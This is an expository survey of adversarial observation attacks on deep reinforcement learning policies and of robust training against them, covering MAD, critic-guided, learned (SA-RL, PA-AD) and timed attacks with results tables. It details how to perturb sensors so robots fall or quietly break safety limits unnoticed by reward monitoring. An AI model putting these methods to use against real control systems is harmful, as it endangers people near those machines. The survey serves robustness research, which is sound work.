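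*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposed the worst-action loss because lowering the probability of the best action doesn't necessarily raise that of the worst. The paper defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more probable. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may still not take the worst one. For example, the third action's probability could rise from 0.00006 to 0.3 without the agent taking it. The loss also uses the victim's Q-values to identify the worst action, so the victim has to be reasonably well trained.

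Pattanaik and colleagues' algorithm adds a check that deals with the first problem. It computes the gradient once, tries random distances along it, and keeps the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. They tested it on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient attack with the check did the most damage, followed by random noise with the same check. Both did more damage than the attack of Huang and colleagues and a version that followed the gradient for the same number of steps without checking. The check therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the loss. However, the tasks have only four and two inputs, so random guesses cover the allowed perturbations well.

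### Making the controls change as much as possible

With continuous controls there is no list of actions to rank, so the attacker needs another measure of success. Zhang and colleagues derived one from a bound on how much return an attack can destroy. The bound uses the total variation distance D_TV between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let s be a clean observation and s′ a perturbed one within the budget. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) the expected return under the strongest attack. Then

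max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and s′ of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | s′))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

and R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. The proof treats the policy and the attacker together as a second policy, then applies an existing bound on how far the returns of two policies can differ. One part of α covers the rewards for different actions, and the other covers the different states that those actions lead to.

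With γ = 0.99, the constant α is about 19,800 times R_max, but the return can never fall by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01 for every observation. It is mainly useful as a guide to what to optimise, since a defender can train the policy to keep the distance small and an attacker can try to make it large.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does the latter. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, which limits the total variation from above. Many robot policies draw each control from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μᵢ from the observation, while the standard deviation σᵢ is the same for all observations. The divergence is then

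D(δ) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(o + δ) − μᵢ(o))² / σᵢ²

and the attacker looks for the δ that makes it largest. Moving a joint's torque by 0.1 counts for more if the policy normally varies that torque very little. For a policy without randomness, the attack sets every σᵢ to 1.

Like the squared difference between controls, D has its lowest value at the clean observation, so its gradient there is zero and the search needs noise to get started. Zhang and colleagues add the noise with Langevin dynamics, in which each step is

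δ ← project(δ + η∇D + √(2η/β) ξ)

Here η is the step size, ξ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and a larger β means less noise. The first step is pure noise, after which the controls differ slightly from their clean values and the gradient points toward a larger difference. Starting PGD at a random point has the same effect.

With one input and one control, the random step also determines the direction of the attack. If μ = 3o and σ = 1, then D = 4.5δ² and the gradient is 9δ. A search that starts at δ = 0.001 moves up to ε, and one that starts at −0.001 moves down to −ε. Both change the control by 3ε. If the control is a car's acceleration, one perturbation speeds the car up and the other slows it down, but MAD gives them the same score.

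### Using a critic to find harmful actions

A critic can distinguish between the two. The attacker searches for the perturbed observation s′ that minimises

Q(s, π(s′))

The first argument stays at the clean observation s because the attack doesn't change the true state. Only the action comes from the perturbed observation.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall on an icy road, and its policy drives faster when the wall looks farther away. The values below are invented.

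| Distance shown | Speed chosen | Q(s′, π(s′)) | Q(s, π(s′)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 8 m/s | 6 | 7 |
| 20 m (true) | 10 m/s | 8 | 8 |
| 25 m | 12 m/s | 10 | 2 |

An attacker who minimises Q(s′, π(s′)) shows the car a wall at 15 metres, because a position close to a wall is bad. The car slows down and loses one point. An attacker who minimises Q(s, π(s′)) instead shows it a wall at 25 metres, and the car drives too fast to stop.

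Pattanaik and colleagues made this mistake in their attack on continuous controls. They used the gradient

∇ₛQ(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂π)(∂π/∂s)

The first term describes how the value would change if the car really were somewhere else, but the attacker cannot move the car. Zhang and colleagues drop this term and report that the corrected attack works better. Including it affected only the search direction, since Pattanaik and colleagues still used the correct quantity to choose among the perturbations they tried. The second term also vanishes if the policy already picks the control that the critic rates highest, because a tiny change in that control has no first-order effect on Q. The search then again needs some noise to get started.

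The attack also depends on the quality of the critic. A critic is a neural network, so it can be wrong about actions that the policy never took in training, and it can be as sensitive to small input changes as the policy. The search may then find a harmless action that the critic wrongly rates as terrible. Some training algorithms don't produce a suitable critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is widely used, learns only V(s), the value of a state. An attacker who minimises V(s′) looks for observations of bad situations, as in the third column of the table, rather than observations that lead to bad actions.

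Zhang and colleagues therefore train a new critic for the attack, using a method they call Robust Sarsa. Sarsa is an older learning algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the victim, records many such sequences, and trains Q to minimise

Σ [r + γQ(s⁺, a⁺) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

where s⁺ and a⁺ are the next observation and action. The first sum makes each value agree with the reward received plus the value of what follows. The second penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. The range of nearby actions grows during training, and Zhang and colleagues compute the worst one with the same kind of bounds they use for certificates.

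This works because the victim is fixed. All the recordings come from one policy, so the values the critic has to learn don't change during training. When a policy is still learning, the values its critic has to learn change as the policy changes.

The second sum made a large difference in some tasks. An attack with an ordinary Sarsa critic reduced the Hopper robot's return to 2,757, while one with the robust critic reduced it to 779. Against a pole-balancing policy trained with the method of Lillicrap and colleagues, the ordinary critic left the return at 1,000, the same as without an attack, and the robust critic reduced it to 92. The ordinary critic worked better against the Humanoid robot, reducing the return to 716, compared with 1,036 for the robust critic. Since neither critic was better in every task, an attacker would do best to try both.

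### The attacks compared on three robots

Zhang and colleagues ran all these attacks on policies trained with PPO for three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Humanoid. The ∞-norm budget was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the others, in normalised units. SA-PPO is their robustly trained version, here the variant trained using Langevin dynamics. Each figure is an average return over 50 episodes.

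| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Minimise V(s′) | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa and MAD combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
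| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |

MAD halved the return of the ordinary Hopper policy but reduced the Walker2d policy's return by only 3%, about as much as random noise did. Robust Sarsa reduced the same Walker2d policy's return by 80% with the same budget. The policy was therefore easy to mislead, but MAD's objective led to the wrong perturbations.

The inequality behind MAD limits the damage a small change in the controls can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a large change does any. Suppose a joint's clean torque is 0.5 and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. MAD picks 0.1 because it is farthest from 0.5. If the robot only takes a shorter step at 0.1 but trips at 0.8, MAD fails to make it fall. An attack guided by a good critic would choose 0.8, although it is the smaller change.

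Minimising V(s′) did almost no harm to Walker2d and Humanoid, as one would expect of an attack with the wrong objective. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues used this attack to perturb observations while training the PPO policies that performed so badly on Hopper. We can therefore learn less from those policies' failure about training against an attack with a better objective.

The combined attack adds the MAD objective to the critic's estimate. It was the strongest attack on the ordinary Hopper and Humanoid policies, but only slightly stronger than Robust Sarsa. The attacker has to weight the two terms by trial and error, because the critic's values can be much larger than the differences between controls.

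### Robust training and attackers with milder aims

SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO's usual training loss. The penalty is the largest value of D that the budget allows, summed over the observations in the training episodes, so the policy learns to keep its controls steady under perturbation. MAD maximises the same quantity, so we would expect SA-PPO to do well against it. Robust Sarsa is the more informative test. Under that attack, SA-PPO still had much higher returns than ordinary PPO, but it lost 60% of its return on Hopper and 47% on Walker2d.

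Later attackers that learn to plan ahead did better still. The robust policies of 2020 did not withstand them, according to both *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). One reason, according to Nakanishi and colleagues, is that a critic trained on undisturbed episodes estimates what happens if the attacker changes one action and then stops, while a critic trained on attacked episodes can also account for later perturbations.

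They also use the example of a valley with two bridges to explain why steady actions aren't enough. The short route crosses a narrow bridge, and the longer route crosses a wide one. In fog, a sensible traveller takes the wide bridge. SA-PPO's penalty makes the traveller's steps less sensitive to the fog, but on the narrow bridge even a small misstep causes a fall. To avoid the narrow bridge, a policy must have learned how harmful a mistake there would be.

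An attacker used for training or testing can aim for less than the worst possible outcome. Nakanishi and colleagues propose an attacker that starts with realistic noise, such as the normally distributed error of a sensor. It draws several noisy observations and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(−Q(s, π(s′))/τ). If the resulting actions have values of 10, 9 and 5 and τ = 2, the attacker picks the third observation 82% of the time. A very large τ gives ordinary noise, and a τ near zero always selects the worst sample.

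*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits how much an attack can lower the best achievable return, because a policy gets no useful reward and learns nothing when the attack makes its task impossible. The attack must preserve a fraction α of the gap between the best return without an attack and the best return under the strongest one. If those returns are 100 and 20 and α = 0.3, a policy that has adapted to the attack must still be able to reach 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. The attack computes the perturbation's direction separately from its size, which a learned critic sets for each situation. In the paper's experiments, training with intermediate values of α produced policies that withstood a wider range of perturbation sizes than training with a fixed size did.

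### Breaking safety limits

For some machines, breaking a safety limit can be worse than earning a low return. Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, such as one point for each time step a car exceeds the speed limit. The policy must maximize its reward while keeping its total cost below a threshold.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked such policies with two critics, one for future cost and one for future reward:

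maximum-cost attack: maximise Q_cost(s, π(s′))

maximum-reward attack: maximise Q_reward(s, π(s′))

The second objective, raising the victim's reward, can make the victim unsafe. An optimal safe policy already earns the most reward that any policy can earn within the safety limit, so a policy that earns more must exceed the limit. An operator who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong. This argument holds only if the attack succeeds in raising the reward and the victim is close to optimal, since a mediocre policy could improve without exceeding the limit.

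Liu and colleagues tested cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. The first rewarded them for running fast but set a speed limit and a boundary on each side. The second rewarded them for running in a circle that was larger than the permitted area. On the first task, both attacks raised the car's average cost from 0.16 to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625.

The maximum-reward attack caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack in four of the six combinations of robot and task, although the two were nearly equal for the running car. For the four-legged runner, the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 121, compared with 66 for the maximum-cost attack. A perfect maximum-cost attacker would cause at least as much cost as any other attacker with the same budget, so the cost critic must have guided the attack poorly. A safe policy rarely breaks the rules, so its cost critic may have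 too few examples of violations to learn from.

Raising the reward didn't always work either. Under the maximum-reward attack, the circling drone's reward fell from 707 to 122, and its cost rose only to 20. The circling car's reward also fell. In four of the six cases, the attack stayed hidden from an operator who monitors the reward.

MAD lowered the reward but hardly raised the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger, just as a car that slows down stays under the speed limit. They improved MAD by using it only when the cost critic predicted a high risk. This version raised the running car's cost to only 3.7, but it raised the circling drone's cost to 29, more than either of the two new attacks did.

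The choice of loss also matters for defence. Liu and colleagues trained safe policies with a penalty on changes in the controls, like that of SA-PPO. This did not protect the four-legged runner, whose costs under the two attacks were 71 and 123, compared with 66 and 121 for the ordinary policy. Training against the maximum-cost attack reduced the costs to 2.2 and 5.3, but also lowered the reward without an attack from 703 to 615.

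These attacks require a cost critic or a reward critic that describes the victim's task. Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who has neither and doesn't know the safety rules. Their attacker learns a model of the constraints from recordings of safe behaviour.

### Attacks on a team of agents

When several agents share a task, those whose observations are correct can make up for the mistakes of the others. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose an attack that anticipates this. The attacker perturbs the observations of some agents, and the search has two stages:

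1. Choose actions for the misled agents that maximise the critic's estimate, assuming that the other agents adjust their own actions within a limited range to reduce it as much as they can.
2. Find perturbations that make each misled agent's policy output its chosen action, by minimising ‖π(o + δ) − a_target‖².

Zhu and colleagues call this a MinMax attack. MinMax-C uses a cost critic, and MinMax-R uses a reward critic. The second stage uses a targeted loss for continuous controls. Unlike MAD, this loss normally has a usable gradient at the clean observation, because the policy's action there differs from the target.

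The table shows their results for a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, three of them misled, and a budget of 0.06. The columns are four algorithms for training safe teams. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| Attack | MACPO | MAPPO-Lag | WCMASAC | HASAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 / 66.1 | 619 / 0.0 | 633 / 7.2 | 543 / 26.9 |
| Random noise | 497 / 128.8 | 597 / 0.0 | 610 / 8.1 | 502 / 46.9 |
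| MAD | 507 / 97.6 | 615 / 0.0 | 626 / 16.2 | 532 / 39.7 |
| Maximum cost | 528 / 122.6 | 624 / 18.6 | 630 / 20.8 | 547 / 42.2 |
| Maximum reward | 551 / 117.9 | 641 / 9.4 | 652 / 15.8 | 574 / 46.7 |
| MinMax-R | 567 / 122.5 | 653 / 12.9 | 661 / 23.6 | 586 / 50.1 |
| MinMax-C | 538 / 129.8 | 627 / 21.4 | 635 / 26.3 | 552 / 46.8 |

The case for using a critic is clearest with MAPPO-Lag, where random noise and MAD caused no cost. With MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise caused about as much cost as MinMax-C, but it also lowered the reward by 29 and 41 points. MinMax-C kept the reward above its normal level, so its advantage in these two cases was that it was harder to notice.

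MinMax-C caused 3 to 7 points more cost than the maximum-cost attack with all four algorithms, but the standard deviations ranged from 8 to 42. The benefit of anticipating the other agents is therefore less certain than the benefit of using a critic. On another task, in which six agents control the running robot HalfCheetah, the two attacks that maximise reward caused the highest costs, as they had for some single robots in 2022.

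Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost, and this limit grows at least with the square of the number of misled agents. The measured growth was slower. With MAPPO-Lag, MinMax-C caused costs of 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 when it misled one, two and three agents.

A larger budget did not always make the attacks stronger. With two or three misled agents, the MinMax attacks on WCMASAC did the most damage at a budget of about 0.06 and less at some higher ones. Either the gradient search missed better perturbations, or the critic led it to actions that were less harmful over the whole episode. The attacks also take about 0.6 seconds per step to compute, so an attacker could not keep up with a robot that acts several times a second.

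## From one observation to a whole episode

A robot has ten decisions to make and stands nine steps from a ledge. Each correct decision earns 1 point. Under its policy, the robot walks forward nine times and turns away at the ledge, for a return of 10. An attacker can perturb any observation so that the policy picks the wrong action. Before the ledge, the wrong action makes the robot stand still, so it earns nothing instead of 1 point. At the ledge, the wrong action makes the robot step off and lose 99 points instead of earning 1, a difference of 100.

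An attacker who does as much damage as possible at every step makes the robot stand still ten times, so the return falls to 0 and the robot never gets near the ledge. An attacker who waits for the tenth decision lowers the return to 9 − 99 = −90 with a single perturbation. Even one earlier perturbation would prevent this, because the robot would then reach the ledge only after its last decision.

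An ordinary critic doesn't help the attacker here, because its estimates leave out later attacks:

| First action | Return without later attacks | Return under the best later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 10 | −90 |
| Stand still | 9 | 0 |

Standing still is the worse action according to the middle column, so an attacker guided by this critic stops the robot immediately. The ranking is reversed in the last column.

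In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use the term "myopic" for attackers that consider only the current step. They prove that all the usual one-step objectives, including those of MAD and the critic-based attacks, can miss the strongest attack. In one of their proofs, the strongest attacker makes the victim's preferred action more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy chooses between an exit worth 6 points and a room where it picks a prize of 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets nothing. The room is worth 8 on average, so the policy enters it with probability 0.7. An attacker who can shift each probability by up to 0.3 can reduce the room's value to 5. If the attacker also pushes the policy away from the room, the policy enters with probability 0.4 and its average return is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6. If the attacker instead pushes it toward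 the room, it always enters and its average return falls to 5.

### The attacker's own decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add the set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s, and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

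If the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP:

- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is the choice of an observation ŝ from B(s).
- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

An observation outside B(s) carries a penalty so large that no optimal attacker would choose it. Finding the best attacker is therefore a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. Its solution satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

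Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Ṽ(s) is the victim's expected return from s under the strongest attack. The attacker chooses the observation that minimises the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, assuming the attack remains as strong as possible. For the robot, with γ = 1, the calculation runs backwards from the ledge. The value is −99 at the ledge, −98 one step earlier, and −90 at the start.

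Zhang and colleagues show that the equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at Ṽ differ by at most D in every state, applying the right-hand side to both gives results at most γD apart for any given observation, because the rewards are the same and only the discounted future values differ. Taking the minimum over the same set of observations cannot widen this gap. Repeating the calculation therefore makes every initial guess converge to the same Ṽ. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 100 shrinks to about 0.004 after 1,000 rounds. The best attacker also needs only one fixed perturbation per state, with no randomness or memory.

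This argument no longer holds if the victim learns during the attack. The attacker's transition probabilities depend on π, so every change in the victim's parameters creates a new environment with a different Ṽ. Experience gathered against the old victim may mislead the attacker, because an observation that used to cause a fall might now cause a harmless step. A victim with fixed parameters and a memory is a milder problem. Earlier perturbations still influence its decisions, so the attacker's state has to include the contents of that memory.

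If the victim can also change its policy, there may be no policy that is best from every state, as Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example. Always taking the first action guarantees returns of 0, 100 and 100 from the three states, while choosing at random guarantees 50 from each. Always taking the first action is the only policy that guarantees 100 from the second and third states, but it guarantees less than random choice from the first state.

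### SA-RL: a network that outputs the perturbation

A computer can solve the Bellman equation exactly only for small tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did so in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* for a grid where an agent must reach a target without touching any traps. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The agent reached the target without an attack but repeatedly ran into a trap under the best attack. The policy was a table with no neural network, so a network that ignores small changes would not have removed this weakness.

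For larger tasks, they train a second neural network as the attacker, a method later papers call SA-RL. At each time step, the attacker receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's parameters, while the victim's stay fixed.

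In SA-RL, the attacker only has to run the victim and record the rewards. The method doesn't use the victim's input gradient, so it also works without read access to the parameters. However, it typically needs millions of time steps of training.

Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, made the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah stop, which left them with small positive returns. SA-RL made them run backwards, with returns of −872 for Ant and −660 for HalfCheetah.

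The attacker's network has to output one number for every entry of the observation. An Ant observation has 111 entries, but a stack of four Atari frames has 28,224, and trial and error is a slow way to find which combinations of pixel changes mislead a network.

### PA-AD: learn the direction, compute the perturbation

Sun and colleagues divide the work between two components in their attack, PA-AD. A learned "director" decides what the victim should do, and an "actor" uses the victim's input gradient to find the perturbation. (This actor is a search procedure, unlike the actor network that controls a robot.) Against a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

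1. The director receives the true state sₜ and names a target action â.
2. The actor computes the input gradient of π(â | s̃) − max π(a | s̃), where s̃ is the perturbed observation and the maximum covers all the other actions. This is the target action's lead over its strongest rival.
3. The actor takes one FGSM step of size ε in the direction that increases this lead.
4. The victim acts on the perturbed observation. If the budget is too small, it may not take the target action.
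5. The environment moves to the next state, and the director records sₜ, â, the negative reward and the new state.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director, and the loop starts again.

If naming a certain action never works in some situation, the director learns this from the rewards. It can then name a less harmful action that the actor can bring about.

Against a policy that samples its actions, the director outputs a list of numbers that add up to zero, one for each action. They specify which probabilities should rise and which should fall. The actor then maximises

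‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos(π(s̃) − π(s), d)

where d is the director's list. The first term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and the second how closely the movement matches the requested direction. For a robot with continuous controls, the director names a vector of target controls and the actor minimises the distance to it.

The director chooses only the direction of a push, not its size, and Sun and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the attack. As the action probabilities in any one state move along a straight line away from the clean ones, the victim's return either falls steadily, rises steadily or stays the same. If a small push in some direction lowers the return, the largest push the budget allows lowers it at least as much. The best director with a perfect actor is therefore an optimal attacker. In practice the director is a trained network and the actor takes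 a single gradient step, so the measured return is only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return.

For an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 pixel values. Even before training, it makes the actor push the policy as far as it can in some direction, much as MAD does, whereas an untrained SA-RL attacker produces something like random noise.

### What planning ahead added

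Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on ordinary DQN agents, averaging each score over 1,000 episodes. "Untargeted" is the one-step attack of Huang and colleagues, and the attack in the next column adds momentum and uses ten steps. "Lowest Q" tries to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value.

| Game | ε | No attack | Untargeted | With momentum | Lowest Q | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
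| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

In Pong, PA-AD made the agent lose every point with a budget of about a twentieth of a grey level, a change so small that rounding to whole grey levels would remove it. After the same number of training steps, SA-RL did little harm in most of the games, as expected given the size of its output.

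The benefit of planning varied. In Seaquest, PA-AD was no better than the momentum attack, which doesn't plan. Against a Pong agent trained with a different algorithm, PA-AD reached −13 and the momentum attack −11, with standard deviations of 6 and 7. In Boxing and RoadRunner, PA-AD did much better than the momentum attack.

On robots trained with PPO, the observations are short enough for SA-RL to work:

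| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, and PA-AD had its largest lead on Ant, which has the most inputs. An Ant policy trained with SA-PPO's penalty on changes in the controls also turned out to be less robust than it had appeared. Its return was 4,292 without an attack and 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack then known, but −1,296 under PA-AD with the same budget.

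Learned attackers are hard to train. Sun and colleagues tried 216 training settings each for SA-RL and PA-AD on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the return below 2,000, compared with roughly a fifth of the PA-AD attackers. Most SA-RL attackers left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, about where it was without an attack. The PA-AD figures for robots come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers. A tester who trains only one attacker may conclude that a fragile policy is safe.

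A 2025 retest, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, gave a different ranking. It tested new PPO policies for the same four robots against attackers trained with PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). SA-RL produced the lowest return on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while PA-AD did so only on Ant. On Hopper, the best SA-RL attacker reduced the return to 871 and the best PA-AD attacker to 1,460.

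The algorithm that trained the attacker sometimes mattered more than the choice between SA-RL and PA-AD. A Walker2d policy trained with SA-PPO's penalty kept a return of about 4,000 against both attacks when PPO trained the attackers, but less than 300 against both when SAC did. An Ant policy trained with the penalty kept a return of 3,196 under the strongest attack in this retest, so this kind of training does not always lead to a collapse like the one to −1,296.

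Certificates were more reliable. The robust DQN agent for BankHeist, which had certificates for 98.4% of its actions at 1/255, scored 1,237 both with and without PA-AD. In RoadRunner at 3/255, the score of a DQN that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained for robustness fell from 39,102 to 9,808 under a 30-step untargeted search and to 1,366 under PA-AD. An A3C agent trained by the same team kept 29,768 of its 30,854 points.

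### Attacking only some of the time

So far the attacker has had the same budget at every step, but an attacker who wants to avoid notice may prefer to interfere rarely. Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues studied this case in 2017. Their "strategically timed attacks" perturb the observation at only some steps.

The attacker can use the policy's action probabilities to identify the important steps. Let c be the probability of the most likely action minus that of the least likely. The attacker perturbs the observation only if c exceeds a threshold β. When the ball in Pong is far away, the policy might assign probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 to its three actions, so c = 0.03. Just before the ball arrives, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so c = 0.96. With β = 0.5, the attacker leaves the first observation unchanged and perturbs the second. Raising β reduces the share of steps attacked.

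The rule treats a strong preference as a sign of high stakes, which it isn't always. The robot near the ledge may assign 99% probability to walking forward at its first step, although a mistake there loses only 1 point. The rule would then attack too early. A strong preference also usually means a wide margin, so the rule tends to select the observations on which a small perturbation is least likely to succeed. Jernej Kos and Dawn Song, also in 2017, used the victim's value function to guide the attack. This function indicates how much the victim still stands to gain, but not whether a single mistake would lose it.

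With a limit of n attacked steps per episode, the exact solution adds the number of remaining attacks to the state. At each step, the attacker compares leaving the victim alone, which leads to Ṽ(s′, n), with attacking, which leads to Ṽ(s′, n − 1). For the robot near the ledge, attacking one of ten possible steps is enough to reach −90. In a task where every mistake does about the same damage, attacking a tenth of the steps would do only about a tenth of the damage of attacking them all.

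Lin and colleagues also proposed an attack that lures the victim to a chosen state. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses a generative model to plan the route. Like PA-AD, it separates planning the victim's actions from searching for perturbations, but the attacker has to pick the destination in advance, whereas PA-AD's director finds harmful destinations from the rewards.

### Budgets for the whole episode

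A limit can also apply to the total size of the perturbations over an episode, such as ‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_T‖₂² ≤ E². Suppose that changing the robot's action always takes a perturbation of length at least 0.3. If each of the ten steps has a limit of 0.2, the attacker never succeeds. If the limit is instead the equivalent total for the episode, 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, the attacker can perturb only the observation at the ledge, which uses just 0.3² = 0.09. A certificate that no perturbation of length 0.2 changes the action therefore protects the robot under the per-step limit but not under the episode limit. Concentrating the attack in one step makes that perturbation larger and easier to notice, so a realistic limit may need both a total and a maximum per step.

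Other recent work restricts how perturbations change over time. Li and colleagues cite a temporally coupled attack from 2024 that used correlations between time steps to further reduce the returns of robust policies. One way to couple perturbations is to require ‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε′ in addition to the usual budget, so that the error drifts like the reading of a badly calibrated sensor. Each perturbation then limits which ones the attacker can choose next.

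This requirement can only reduce the attacker's options, so a perfect attacker without it would do at least as much damage. If a coupled attack does more damage than the standard ones, the standard attacks must have missed more damaging observation changes.

An attacker can also concentrate the perturbation on certain entries of the observation. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's sensor readings, it wavered but reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

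The authors chose the front readings by hand for that demonstration. Their attack, STAR, learns a mask that reduces the perturbation of unimportant entries. An input gradient also ranks the entries, but by their influence on the current action, which may have little effect on the return. STAR's training objective has a second term that rewards driving the victim into many different states, some of which it may handle badly. STAR outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's experiments.

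The reward-preserving attacks of 2026 deliberately limit the damage, so they suit training better than the search for a worst case.

### Training against an attacker that learns

The 2021 paper that introduced SA-RL also used it for defence, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA trains the agent on observations perturbed by a fixed attacker, then trains the attacker against the fixed agent, and repeats the cycle. Because only one learns at a time, each faces an environment that stays the same during its turn.

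During the agent's turn, the fixed attacker partly hides the true state, so the agent can benefit from remembering the past. If the agent knows it was in cell 4 and moved one cell to the right, it can doubt a report that it is now in cell 6. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attacker's effect. For robots, they used a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

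On Ant, ATLA without memory had a return of only 33 under the strongest of six kinds of attack. Adding memory raised this to 716, and adding SA-PPO's penalty as well raised it to 3,765. The penalty alone, without ATLA or memory, gave 2,511. Training against a learned attacker therefore helped on this robot mainly when combined with a network whose output changes little under small perturbations. Memory alone did not protect the policy, since an ordinary recurrent policy had a return of −513.

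Sun and colleagues then tested ATLA policies with PA-AD. They also trained new policies against PA-AD and called this training method PA-ATLA. Each cell gives the return under SA-RL and then under PA-AD. The ATLA policies have both memory and the penalty.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
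| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

Each method did best against the attacker it had trained with. PA-ATLA scored at most 243 points below ATLA under SA-RL attacks, but more than 1,000 points above it on every robot under PA-AD attacks. Training against the stronger attacker was therefore the better choice, though it doesn't guarantee good performance against other attackers.

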